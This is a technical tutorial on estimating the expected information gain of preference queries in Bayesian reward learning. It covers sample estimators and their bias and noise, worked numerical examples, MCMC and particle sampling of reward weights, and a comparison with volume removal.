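# Estimating the expected information gain of preference queries when the reward posterior is intractable

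## What has to be computed, and why it is hard

Preference-based reward learning infers what a person wants from their choices between two or more options. Each question is called a query. A program uses the answers to fit a reward model, a function with adjustable parameters that gives every option a score, and engineers then train a robot or a language model to score well. People find comparisons easy to make, but each one carries little information, and collecting thousands of them is slow and expensive. Active learning reduces the number needed by choosing the queries instead of drawing them at random. One standard rule picks the query with the largest expected information gain (EIG), which is the amount by which the answer should, on average, reduce uncertainty about the reward parameters. For almost every reward model in use, however, the EIG cannot be computed exactly.

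*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that clears plates from a kitchen table and has to learn how fast its owner wants it to move. At first, every speed between 0 and 10 m/s is equally likely. The robot can show the owner two movements and ask which one they prefer, but only a limited number of times. It could compare 4.9 with 5.1 m/s, which splits the range of possible preferences exactly in half, or it could compare two speeds that are further apart. Language model developers face the same kind of choice, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats as a problem of experimental design. They must choose which prompt and pair of responses to show an annotator next, on a limited annotation budget.

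### From answers to a distribution over rewards

Learning from an answer requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the logistic choice model, also called the Bradley-Terry model. Write $R_\theta(A)$ for the score that a reward model with parameters $\theta$ gives to option $A$. Then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid \theta) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[R_\theta(A) - R_\theta(B)]\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

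$\beta$ represents the person's consistency. With $\beta = 1$, the person has a 50% chance of picking either of two options with equal scores, a 73% chance of picking the higher-scoring option when the scores differ by one unit, and a 95% chance when they differ by three. For a choice among more than two options, the chance of picking each one is proportional to the exponential of its score. The answer probability is the probability of a given answer under one particular setting of $\theta$. Since the formula contains only a difference, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so comparisons can reveal only relative rewards, as Liu and colleagues point out.

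The simplest reward model is a weighted sum of features, $R_w(A) = w^\top \phi(A)$, where $w$ contains the reward weights and $\phi(A)$ contains the features, such as the speed of a movement and its distance from obstacles. For text, $\phi$ can be a language model's internal representation of a prompt and response, which has 4,096 components in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3. Training a neural reward model also adjusts the network that produces the features.

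Let $D$ be the list of queries $Q_1, \dots, Q_n$ asked so far with their answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and let the prior $p(\theta)$ describe what seemed plausible before the first question. Bayes' rule combines them:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid Q_i, \theta).$$

This distribution is the reward posterior. It shifts weight toward parameter settings that made the observed answers likely, and the constant $Z$ makes the total weight equal to one.

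### Entropy and the two forms of the information gain

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For an answer with probabilities $p(y)$, it is $H = -\sum_y p(y) \log p(y)$; for continuous parameters, an integral replaces the sum. Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats; one bit is about 0.693 nats. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and a coin that lands heads 95% of the time has 0.29 bits.

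Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 that an experimenter should choose the experiment with the largest expected fall in entropy from prior to posterior. For a preference query $Q$ this reads

$$\mathrm{EIG}(Q) = H(\theta \mid D) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(\theta \mid y, Q, D)\big].$$

The expectation is over the answers the person might give, because the program has to choose a query before it receives an answer. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, list the properties that make expected information gain attractive. It is never negative, although a single surprising answer can leave the program less certain. It is zero only when the answer and the parameters are independent. It also keeps its value under any one-to-one change of parameters, so measuring the robot's speed in kilometres per hour does not change the ranking of queries.

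The second form of the same quantity comes from Bayes' rule. For any answer $y$,

$$\log \frac{p(\theta \mid y, Q, D)}{p(\theta \mid D)} = \log \frac{P(y \mid Q, \theta)}{P(y \mid Q, D)}, \qquad P(y \mid Q, D) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[P(y \mid Q, \theta)\big],$$

where $\theta$ follows the current reward posterior. Averaging the left side over parameters and answers gives the first form of EIG. Averaging the right side gives

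$$\mathrm{EIG}(Q) = H(y \mid Q, D) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(y \mid Q, \theta)\big],$$

the entropy of the predicted answer minus the average entropy that the answer would have if the parameters were known. Both forms are the mutual information between answer and parameters.

A small example shows that the two forms agree. Suppose only two reward functions remain, equally probable, and on some query the first predicts "A" with probability 0.95 and the second with probability 0.05. In the first form, the program starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which function is right. After either answer, Bayes' rule gives odds of 95 to 5, which have an entropy of 0.29 bits, so the expected reduction is 0.71 bits. In the second form, the averaged prediction is 50-50, with an entropy of 1 bit, and each function's own prediction has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so the difference is again 0.71 bits.

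The second form is much easier to compute, which is why Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) used it in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. The first form requires a new posterior for every possible answer to every candidate query. A robot with 1,000 stored trajectories (complete movements) has 499,500 pairs to choose from, so a single round of selection would require 999,000 hypothetical posteriors. The program would then have to estimate the entropy of each one in a space that may have thousands of dimensions, where estimates from samples are prone to bias, an error that averaging repeated estimates does not remove. The second form uses only the current posterior. Both of its entropies concern the answer, and for a two-way comparison each can be calculated from one number, the probability of "A". Houlsby and colleagues also showed that learning from pairs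 reduces to yes-or-no classification with the pair as input, and they derived a closed-form approximation for a case with a Gaussian posterior.

A two-way answer conveys at most 1 bit. Narrowing the owner's preferred speed from a range of 10 m/s to 0.1 m/s takes $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits, so it needs at least seven comparisons, even if every one were perfect. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) notes that gains should also shrink as learning proceeds. An estimation error that was harmless in the first few rounds, when scores were large, can then change which query is chosen in later rounds, when scores are small.

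### Why an uncertain answer can be worth nothing

The question whose answer is hardest to predict is not always the most informative, because an answer can be unpredictable for two reasons. Plausible reward functions may make different predictions, which is epistemic uncertainty that more answers can remove. There is also answer noise, meaning that the person would waver even if the program knew their reward function exactly. The first term of the second form of EIG includes both kinds of uncertainty, and the second term subtracts the noise.

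If every plausible reward function gives each of a query's two answers probability 1/2, the predicted answer has the maximum entropy of 1 bit. The average entropy given the parameters is also 1 bit, so the score is zero. Since all the candidates assign the same probability to "A", observing "A" favours none of them over the rest.

Scoring the robot's two options in the same way requires a reward function. Suppose the reward drops by one unit for each metre per second between the shown speed and the preferred one, with $\beta = 1$. The rewards for 4.9 and 5.1 m/s never differ by more than 0.2, so the owner picks the better speed at most 55% of the time, and the query is worth about 0.007 bits. Comparing 2 with 8 m/s also splits the range in half, but most owners would have a clear favourite, so the query is worth about 0.76 bits, roughly a hundred times as much.

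Criteria that ignore the noise term select poor queries in practice. Houlsby and colleagues attribute some earlier classifiers' repeated queries near the decision boundary, where labels are noisiest, to this omission. Bıyık and colleagues found a worse case in volume removal, a popular rule in robotics that scores a query by how much of the unnormalised distribution over rewards its answer is expected to eliminate. They proved that a query with two identical trajectories maximises this score, even though it minimises EIG. They argue that volume removal had worked only because optimisers got stuck at local solutions before reaching this global optimum.

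EIG has limits that better estimation cannot fix. It rewards any reduction in parameter entropy, even along directions that don't affect the robot's final behavior. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) cites earlier work by Wilde and colleagues for the point that entropy may be the wrong target when the designer has a different goal. EIG also depends on the choice model being roughly right, because it is calculated from predicted answers.

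### Three separate difficulties

The first difficulty is that the reward posterior has no closed form. Huan and colleagues describe an easier case. If the data depend linearly on the parameters, with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, then the posterior is also Gaussian, its covariance matrix does not depend on the answer, and EIG is half the drop in the log-determinant of the covariance from prior to posterior. A preference answer instead multiplies the prior by an S-shaped curve. The product of a Gaussian and several such curves belongs to no standard family, and $Z$ is an integral over all the parameters. Computing it on a grid with ten values per parameter takes a thousand points for three parameters and ten billion for ten.

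Even with samples from the posterior, EIG requires estimating an average inside another average, because its formula contains the logarithm of $P(y \mid Q, D)$, which is itself an average over the posterior. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, call EIG "doubly intractable" for this reason. When a sample average replaces the inner average, the estimated logarithm is too low on average, because the logarithm curves downwards and an underestimate lowers it by more than an equal overestimate raises it. Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2018), in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, proved that any strictly curved function produces a bias of this kind when the inner average is noisy. They also showed that the problem is mild when the possible answers form a short list, because a program can estimate one average per answer, as the usual sample estimator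 for two-way comparisons does, and the error then shrinks at the rate of ordinary sampling. If the answers are continuous or too numerous to list, the program has to simulate them and approximate the inner average afresh for each one.

The EIG score then has to be maximised over the possible queries. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, note that $N$ trajectories yield $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, or about 50 million for 10,000 trajectories. If the robot can invent new movements, the set of queries is continuous, and *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) searches it with a quasi-Newton method, an optimiser that follows the slope of the score and builds up an estimate of its curvature. Each step of the search requires another estimate of EIG. Choosing the best whole sequence of queries is NP-hard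 in general, so nearly everyone chooses greedily, one query at a time. Bıyık and colleagues give a guarantee that greedy choice stays close to the best sequence, but it assumes a finite set of queries and no sampling error.

How much each difficulty matters depends on the reward model and on the form of the answer. When the reward is linear in a handful of features, the posterior is manageable because it has a single peak under a Gaussian prior and takes little computation to sample. With only two possible answers, the logarithm causes little trouble. The search remains hard, especially when each option is a long movement with many control inputs.

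For neural reward models, the main difficulty is the posterior. A full covariance matrix for a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries, and Zhou and Biyik report that the original work on this score used only low-dimensional models because it needed posterior samples. Others have used ensembles, which are several networks trained separately, or dropout, which switches off random parts of one network. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) treats the networks produced by either method as approximate posterior samples. The answers are still binary, so the logarithm adds no new difficulty, but the search problem returns with language models because they have an enormous range of possible responses.

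When a query has many possible answers, the average inside the logarithm takes a lot of computation, even if the posterior is easy to sample. Picking the best of five options allows only three more answers than a binary query, but ranking ten options allows 3,628,800, and a rating on a continuous scale allows infinitely many.

### The procedure in order

1. Fix the choice model, the reward model and the prior.
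2. Represent the current reward posterior, usually by drawing samples from it or from an approximation to it.
3. Assemble a pool of candidate queries, or set up a search over a continuous set.
4. For each candidate, compute the answer probabilities under every posterior sample and estimate the EIG from them.
5. Put the query with the highest estimate to the person.
6. Apply Bayes' rule to the answer and return to step 2. Stop when the budget runs out or, if each question carries a cost in the same units as information, when no remaining query has an EIG as large as its cost. Bıyık and colleagues proved this second stopping rule optimal for a program that greedily maximises information gain minus cost.

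## Scoring a two-way comparison from posterior samples

Suppose a program already has $M$ posterior samples $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$, each of them one setting of the reward parameters. It can then estimate the EIG of a comparison between $A$ and $B$ in four steps:

1. For each sample, compute the answer probability $p_m = \sigma\big(\beta[R_{\theta_m}(A) - R_{\theta_m}(B)]\big)$.
2. Average these probabilities to get $\bar p$, and compute the entropy of $\bar p$.
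3. Compute the entropy of each $p_m$ separately, and average those entropies.
4. Subtract the result of step 3 from the result of step 2.

In symbols, with $h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{EIG}}(Q) = h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} h(p_m).$$

This is the sample estimator. Bıyık and colleagues wrote it in a form that also covers a choice among $K$ options:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{EIG}}(Q) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{y \in Q}\;\sum_{m=1}^{M} P(y \mid Q, \theta_m)\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{M \cdot P(y \mid Q, \theta_m)}{\sum_{m'} P(y \mid Q, \theta_{m'})}\right).$$

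Splitting the logarithm of the fraction into two terms recovers the four steps. The numerator's term gives minus the average entropy, and the denominator's term gives the entropy of the average prediction. The derivation replaces the integral inside the logarithm with a sample average, and reuses the same samples to approximate the average outside it. The sum over answers is exact because the program can list them all.

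For each sample, the formula's sum over answers is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of that sample's prediction from the average prediction, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. The score is the average of these divergences, so it cannot be negative. *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) places this interpretation in a wider family of uncertainty measures. The score is also the exact EIG for a posterior that consists of just the $M$ samples, all equally likely, so it cannot exceed $\log_2 M$ bits, or $\log_2 K$ bits for $K$ possible answers. With five samples, a choice among ten options can score at most 2.3 bits, although it could in principle convey 3.3.

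A query can have more possible answers than options. Bıyık and colleagues also let people reply "About Equal" to a two-way comparison, and their model includes a threshold $\delta$, the smallest reward difference a person notices. With $\delta = 1$ and two identical options, the model gives "About Equal" a 46% chance and each option a 27% chance of being chosen. If the rewards differ by three units, the better option has an 88% chance and "About Equal" has 10%. The program computes three probabilities per sample instead of two, and the rest of the formula stays the same.

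### What one score costs

The denominator in the formula is the same for every sample, so the program computes it only once per answer. Scoring a query then takes computation proportional to $M \times K$, the same order as volume removal. With a linear reward, computing each two-way answer probability takes one dot product between the reward weights and the difference in features.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) generated 500,000 random queries in advance and stored their features, so each round of selection looped over a fixed list. With 100 samples and the four features of the paper's driving task, one round takes 50 million answer probabilities and 200 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

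A neural reward model takes much more computation because it has to process every state of every option. Zhou and Biyik score a pool of 150,000 pairs of movement segments, each 50 steps long. With 100 posterior samples, that takes up to 1.5 billion evaluations of a small network per round. If the same segments appear in many pairs, the program can compute each segment's reward only once per sample, then subtract rewards to score the pairs.

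### Four samples worked by hand

On the first of three candidate queries, four posterior samples give "A" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The average probability is 0.55, which has an entropy of 0.993 bits. The samples' individual entropies are 0.469, 0.722, 0.881 and 0.722 bits, with an average of 0.699. The score is the difference, 0.294 bits. The divergence form gives the same result. The divergences of the four samples' predictions from the average prediction are 0.42, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.37 bits, and their mean is 0.294.

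| Answer probabilities for "A" | Entropy of the mean | Mean of the entropies | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.699 | 0.294 |
| 0.95, 0.9, 0.1, 0.05 | 1.000 | 0.378 | 0.622 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

The program would ask the second query. The third scores zero because its uncertainty is all answer noise.

### Why the estimate is low on average

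Suppose the samples are independent draws from the exact posterior. Step 3 then has no bias, because it is an ordinary average. Step 2 does have a bias. The sample mean $\bar p$ varies around the true mean $p$, and entropy is concave, meaning that its graph curves downwards, so the average of $h(\bar p)$ is below $h(p)$. The score is therefore too low on average. (Using fresh samples for the average inside the logarithm produces an upward bias instead.)

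A second-order Taylor expansion gives the size of the error. In nats, the second derivative of $h$ is $-1/[p(1-p)]$. Let $v$ be the variance of the answer probability across the posterior. If the answer probabilities stay close to $p$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[h(p_m)] \approx h(p) - \frac{v}{2p(1-p)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{EIG} \approx \frac{v}{2p(1-p)}.$$

The EIG is thus roughly the disagreement $v$ divided by twice the answer noise $p(1-p)$. For example, if the samples give answer probabilities of 0.6, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.4, their variance is 0.00625 and the formula gives 0.0125 nats, or 0.0180 bits. The full calculation gives 0.0181 bits. The formula is less accurate when the samples disagree strongly. For the second query in the table, it gives 0.52 bits, while the full calculation gives 0.62.

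The mean of $M$ independent samples has variance $v/M$. The same expansion, applied to $h(\bar p)$, gives

$$\text{bias} \approx -\frac{v}{2Mp(1-p)} \approx -\frac{\mathrm{EIG}}{M}.$$

The average score is thus about $(1 - 1/M)$ times the true EIG, which makes it about 20% too low with five samples and 1% too low with 100. For $K$ answers, $\sum_y \mathrm{Var}(p_y)/(2p_y)$ replaces $v/[2p(1-p)]$, and the ratio of bias to EIG stays the same.

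The factor $(1 - 1/M)$ is the same for every query, so it doesn't change the order of their average scores, but only to the extent that the expansion is accurate. For example, if half the posterior mass gives "A" probability 1 and the other half gives "B" probability 1, the query's expected information gain is exactly 1 bit. With five samples, its average score is 0.83 bits, which is 17% too low rather than the 20% implied by the factor.

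The formula is less accurate when disagreement is rare. Suppose 99% of the posterior mass is on reward functions that give "A" with certainty, and 1% is on reward functions that give "B" with certainty. The query's expected information gain is 0.081 bits, but with 100 samples its average score is about 10% too low, while the formula predicts 1%. There is a 37% chance that all 100 samples give "A", which makes the score zero.

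Bias matters more when a program uses the size of the scores as well as their ranking. The main example is the stopping rule that compares information with cost. If the best remaining query is worth 0.10 bits and costs the equivalent of 0.09, the program should ask it. But with five samples the query's estimated score averages 0.08, so the program will often stop too early. In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues set the constant in their cost function from estimated scores, so a shrinkage common to all scores would largely cancel. It would not cancel if a designer set the cost directly in bits. In the same paper, they no longer claim their earlier guarantee for greedy selection, because an answer can make a later question more informative.

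A jackknife correction removes most of the bias. The program recomputes the score $M$ times, leaving out one sample each time, and combines the results as

$$\widehat{\mathrm{EIG}}_{\text{jack}} = M\,\widehat{\mathrm{EIG}} - (M-1)\,\overline{\mathrm{EIG}}_{-1},$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{EIG}}_{-1}$ is the average of the leave-one-out scores. For the first query in the table these scores average 0.264 bits, so the corrected value is $4 \times 0.294 - 3 \times 0.264 = 0.385$ bits. Dividing 0.294 by $1 - 1/4$ gives nearly the same, 0.392. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) applied the jackknife to this estimator and found that average scores then stayed mostly flat as the number of samples changed. It also warns that the correction can fail with few samples, particularly when predictions lie near 0 or 1, as in the example of rare disagreement.

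### Noise and the ranking of queries

Each set of samples also gives a somewhat different score, and these random errors differ from query to query, so they can change the ranking. Expanding every $h(p_m)$ around $\bar p$ shows that

$$\widehat{\mathrm{EIG}} \approx \frac{s^2}{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m - \bar p)^2.$$

When disagreement is small, the score is therefore a sample variance divided by a factor that hardly changes between sets of samples. If the answer probabilities vary across the posterior in a roughly Gaussian way, $M s^2 / v$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $M-1$ degrees of freedom. That distribution has mean $M-1$ and variance $2(M-1)$. The mean reproduces the factor $(1 - 1/M)$, and the ratio of standard deviation to mean gives

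$$\text{relative standard deviation of a score} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{M-1}}.$$

The table below applies these formulas. Its last column gives the chance that a query with a true value of 0.10 bits scores higher than one with a true value of 0.12 bits, assuming their answer probabilities vary independently of each other across the posterior.

| Samples $M$ | Bias | Noise in one score | Chance of ranking 0.10 above 0.12 |
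|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −20% | 71% | 43% |
| 20 | −5% | 32% | 35% |
| 100 | −1% | 14% | 18% |
| 1,000 | −0.1% | 4.5% | 0.2% |

Bias falls in proportion to $1/M$ and noise only as $1/\sqrt{M}$, so noise dominates at every sample size in the table. With five samples, choosing between these two queries by score is little better than choosing at random. Choosing the worse query loses only 0.02 bits here. The mistake is more serious when a pool contains a few very good queries and many mediocre ones, because the program picks the highest score and each mediocre query has its own chance of an inflated one.

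The Gaussian assumption can overestimate or underestimate the noise. For the query that splits the posterior into two equal halves that predict opposite answers with certainty, the noise at five samples is 29% of the average score, well below the 71% the assumption gives, because the score cannot exceed 1 bit. For the query on which only 1% of the posterior differs from the rest, the noise at 100 samples is about 90%, not 14%, because the score depends almost entirely on how many samples the program draws from that 1%.

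### Choices that make the scores more reliable

**Same samples for every candidate.** A program should score the whole pool with one set of samples. Besides saving work, this makes part of the error common to related queries. If the answer probabilities of two queries have correlation $\rho$ across the posterior, and both vary in the Gaussian way just described, the relative standard deviation of the ratio of their scores is about

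$$2\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho^2}{M-1}}.$$

With 100 samples and $\rho = 0.9$, this is 9%. Drawing separate samples for the two queries would raise it to 20%. Shared samples also make the score a fixed, smooth function of the query when the rewards are smooth, so an optimiser can follow its gradient without the function changing between steps. The program should still draw new samples after each answer, as *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* describes for standard one-at-a-time selection, because the answer changes the posterior. Redrawing also limits the effect of an unlucky set of samples to one round.

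**Weighted samples.** Some sampling methods attach a weight $a_m$ to each sample, with the weights adding up to one. The estimator then becomes

$$\widehat{\mathrm{EIG}}(Q) = h\Big(\sum_m a_m p_m\Big) - \sum_m a_m h(p_m).$$

Weights also let a program reuse old samples after an answer. The program multiplies each weight by the probability of that answer under the corresponding sample, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If the person in the four-sample example answers "A" to the first query, the weights change from 0.25 each to 0.41, 0.36, 0.14 and 0.09. If the second row of that table uses the same four samples in the same order, the second query's score then falls from 0.62 to 0.46 bits, because the first answer has already provided some of the information that the second would have.

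Unequal weights reduce the effective number of samples. A common measure is the effective sample size, $1/\sum_m a_m^2$, which is 3.1 in this example. As a rough guide, it can replace $M$ in the formulas for bias and noise. Dependence between successive samples from a Markov chain also reduces the effective number.

**Nuisance parameters.** If the person's consistency $\beta$ is unknown, the program may sample it along with the reward weights. The plain estimator then also gives high scores to queries that mainly reveal how consistent the person is. Houlsby and colleagues give a version that ignores such nuisance parameters. For each setting of the reward weights, the program averages the answer probability over several plausible values of $\beta$ before computing the entropy in step 3. Bıyık and colleagues compute the information about the reward weights at each fixed value of the extra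 parameters, then average over those values. They report that an unknown threshold for "About Equal" caused no trouble in practice.

In 32-bit arithmetic, $\sigma(z)$ rounds to exactly 1 once $z$ exceeds about 16.6, and in 64-bit arithmetic once it exceeds about 36.7. The other answer's probability is then computed as zero, and the term $0 \times \log 0$ evaluates to NaN, which can make the entire score NaN. Zhou and Biyik generated their synthetic answers with $\beta = 7$, at which a reward difference of 2.4 is enough to reach the 32-bit limit.

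The remedy is to compute the entropy directly from the scaled reward difference $z = \beta[R_\theta(A) - R_\theta(B)]$. In nats,

$$h(\sigma(z)) = \log\big(1 + e^{-|z|}\big) + |z|\,\sigma(-|z|).$$

Both terms are positive and neither can overflow. A standard "log1p" routine keeps the first term accurate when $e^{-|z|}$ is tiny. For the entropy of the mean, the program can average the probabilities of "A" and "B" separately, which avoids computing a very small probability by subtracting the other from 1.

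Late in learning, step 4 can also lose precision because it subtracts two nearly equal entropies. In 32-bit arithmetic, each entropy near 1 bit has a rounding error of up to about $10^{-7}$, so a score of $10^{-6}$ has at most one reliable digit. Using 64-bit numbers for this step avoids the problem. The estimator cannot produce a score below zero or above $\log_2 K$, so a score clearly outside this range always indicates an error in the code or the arithmetic.

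For a linear reward with a few features, extra samples take so little computation that a thousand or more is a sensible default. If the pool is very large, the program can score all of it with 100 samples and then rescore only the best candidates with many more. For the pool of 500,000, rescoring the top 1,000 with 10,000 samples adds 10 million answer probabilities to the original 50 million. To test whether $M$ is large enough, the program can score the leading candidates with two independent sets of samples. If the two sets produce different winners whose scores differ by more than a trivial amount, $M$ is too small.

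For neural reward models, the number of samples often depends on how many the posterior method can supply. In their main experiments, Zhou and Biyik used five networks for the ensemble, which has to train each one. They used 100 samples for every other method, including their own, which keeps a Gaussian posterior over 200 directions in parameter space. They also varied $M$ from 5 to 150, with three runs at each setting, and measured the log-likelihood of held-out answers, where values closer to zero are better. Their own method showed no clear trend, scoring −0.220 with five samples, −0.255 with 100 and −0.223 with 150. The ensemble improved from −0.518 with five networks to −0.308 with 100, but fell to −0.368 with 150.

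These results do not establish that five samples are enough to rank queries. In the main experiments, Zhou and Biyik's method did not perform significantly better with active selection than with random queries ($p = 0.077$), so more accurate scores could do little to improve the outcome. The ensemble's improvement is also hard to attribute to better query selection, because a larger ensemble averages more networks when it predicts the held-out answers.

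## Sampling reward weights with Markov chains and particles

The sample estimator requires posterior samples, which a program can draw directly when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The usual method is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which produces dependent samples from a distribution known only up to a constant, so the program never has to compute the intractable $Z$.

In robotics, this line of work starts with *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017). Their program learned how a simulated car should drive by synthesising pairs of trajectories and asking which was better. It represented the remaining uncertainty as a log-concave distribution over reward weights, whose logarithm curves downwards everywhere and so has only one peak. Later papers changed the query score, the prior and sometimes the reward model, but most kept the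 same loop of asking, updating and sampling again.

### One Metropolis step

For each answered query $i$, let $\psi_i$ be the features of the chosen option minus those of the rejected one. Robotics papers usually restrict the weights to the unit ball, the set of vectors with length at most 1, and start from a uniform prior over it. Some such limit is necessary. If one direction of $w$ agrees with every answer, the likelihood keeps rising as the weights grow longer, and a flat prior without a boundary would let them grow forever. The unnormalised posterior is

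$$g(w) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(\beta\, w^\top \psi_i) \quad \text{if } \lVert w \rVert \le 1, \qquad g(w) = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The Metropolis algorithm explores this distribution with a random walk. From the current weights $w$, each step goes as follows:

1. Propose $w' = w + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small random vector from a Gaussian centred on zero.
2. If $w'$ lies outside the unit ball, stay at $w$.
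3. Otherwise compute $r = g(w')/g(w)$, and move to $w'$ with probability $\min(1, r)$.
4. Record the current position, even if the chain has not moved.

The constant $Z$ would appear in both the numerator and the denominator of $r$, so it cancels.

Suppose there are two features, speed and clearance from obstacles, with $\beta = 1$. The person first chose a movement that was two units faster than the alternative and had the same clearance, so $\psi_1 = (2, 0)$. They then chose one that was one unit faster but passed two units closer to an obstacle, so $\psi_2 = (1, -2)$. At $w = (0.5, 0.2)$ these answers have probabilities $\sigma(1.0) = 0.731$ and $\sigma(0.1) = 0.525$, so $g(w) = 0.384$. The chain proposes $w' = (0.3, 0.4)$, which puts more weight on clearance. The probabilities there are 0.646 and 0.378, so $g(w') = 0.244$. The chain accepts the move with probability $0.244/0.384 = 0.64$.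 If the proposal were $(0.9, 0.5)$ instead, its length would be 1.03, so the chain would reject it and record $(0.5, 0.2)$ again.

Redrawing until a proposal falls inside the ball gives the wrong distribution. Near the boundary, part of the proposal distribution falls outside the ball, so redrawing makes a move from there to the interior more likely than the reverse move. The acceptance rule above assumes that the two are equally likely.

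### Burn-in, thinning and effective sample size

The first positions of a chain depend on where it started, so the program discards them as burn-in. A common check is to run several chains from scattered starting points. If their averages still differ noticeably after the burn-in, the chains are too short.

Successive positions are also correlated. If $\rho_k$ is the correlation between positions $k$ steps apart, then $N$ recorded positions are worth about

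$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + 2\sum_{k \ge 1} \rho_k}$$

independent samples. If the correlation is 0.95 after one step and decays geometrically, 10,000 positions are worth 256 independent samples. The relevant correlation is that of the quantity being averaged, so it makes sense to measure it on the answer probabilities of a few promising queries as well as on the weights.

Thinning means keeping only every $k$-th position. Keeping every 50th of those 10,000 leaves 200 samples, worth about 171 independent ones. Statisticians often advise against thinning because it loses information, but here the computation it saves far outweighs that loss. After 15 answers, running a chain for 10,000 steps requires computing 150,000 answer probabilities. Evaluating a pool of 500,000 queries then requires another 500,000 for each sample kept.

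The proposal step size also needs tuning. Tiny steps are nearly always accepted but barely move the chain, and large ones are nearly always rejected. For roughly Gaussian posteriors, the theoretically optimal acceptance rate is about 44% with one parameter and about 23% with many. The posterior narrows as answers arrive, so a step size that worked for the second query will usually be too large for the twentieth.

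After each answer, $g$ gains one factor and the program runs a new chain. The new chain can start from the last position of the previous one, which is usually still a plausible setting, so it needs only a short burn-in.

### Reweighting particles

A particle method keeps one set of weighted samples and updates the weights instead of drawing a new set. The update is the reweighting shown earlier with four samples, and it requires computing one probability per particle. But the particles stay in place as the posterior narrows.

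In a small example with two features and reward weights of length 1, each possible reward is a direction on a circle. Eight particles are spaced 45° apart, starting at 0°. The two options in every query differ by four units in feature space, and $\beta = 1$. The person's four answers favour the directions 0°, 90°, −45° and 112.5°.

| Answers so far | Effective number of particles | Largest weight |
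|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 13% |
| 1 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 2 | 3.1 | 45% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 77% |

After four answers, the particle at 45° has most of the weight, but the true posterior spreads smoothly over directions on both sides of it. A query whose options differ along 135° would help distinguish those directions. Its expected information gain is 0.15 bits when computed with the eight particles and 0.23 bits when integrated over the whole circle, so the collapsed set underestimates the gain by about a third.

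Adding particles does little to delay the collapse. If each answer rules out half the posterior with certainty, 1,000 particles are down to about one after ten answers, and doubling the number of particles allows only one more answer. More informative queries eliminate particles faster, so a program that maximises EIG runs out of them especially quickly.

To deal with this, the program resamples when the effective number of particles falls below a threshold, often half the total. It draws a new set with replacement in proportion to the weights, then makes all the weights equal. Heavy particles now appear several times and light ones disappear. The copies add nothing new until the program perturbs them. The simplest way is to add random noise, but each round makes the distribution wider than the answers justify. Pulling every particle slightly toward the mean before adding the noise can keep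 the overall mean and covariance unchanged. Running a few Metropolis steps from each particle on the full unnormalised posterior is more accurate, because it leaves the correct distribution unchanged. With 1,000 particles, ten steps each and 15 answers, this requires computing 150,000 answer probabilities, the same number as for the long chain, but the particles can move in parallel.

For a linear reward with few features, particles save little computation, and rerunning the chain is simpler. Bıyık and colleagues used Metropolis-Hastings, the general form of the algorithm above, in all their experiments.

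### Volume removal and why information gain replaced it

Sadigh and colleagues did not use EIG. Their score was volume removal. Let $\bar p_y$ be the average probability of answer $y$ over the posterior samples. Multiplying the posterior by the likelihood of $y$ without renormalising leaves a total mass of $\bar p_y$, so the answer removes $1 - \bar p_y$. Averaging over the possible answers gives

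$$V(Q) = \sum_y \bar p_y (1 - \bar p_y) = 1 - \sum_y \bar p_y^{\,2},$$

which is $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$ for a two-way comparison. (The original version maximised the smaller of the two removals instead of their average.) The score depends only on the average prediction, so a pair of identical trajectories, with $\bar p = 1/2$, gets the maximum of 0.5. In the earlier table of four-sample queries, the first was worth 0.294 bits and the third was worth nothing, but volume removal scores them 0.495 and 0.5 and would ask the worthless one.

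Adding an "About Equal" button only partly corrects volume removal's preference for identical options. With a threshold of $\delta = 1$, identical options score 0.642, below the maximum of 0.667 for three answers, so they are no longer the best possible query, as Bıyık and colleagues point out. But a query for which half the posterior predicts "A" with certainty and the other half predicts "B" with certainty scores only 0.5, so volume removal still ranks it below the identical pair.

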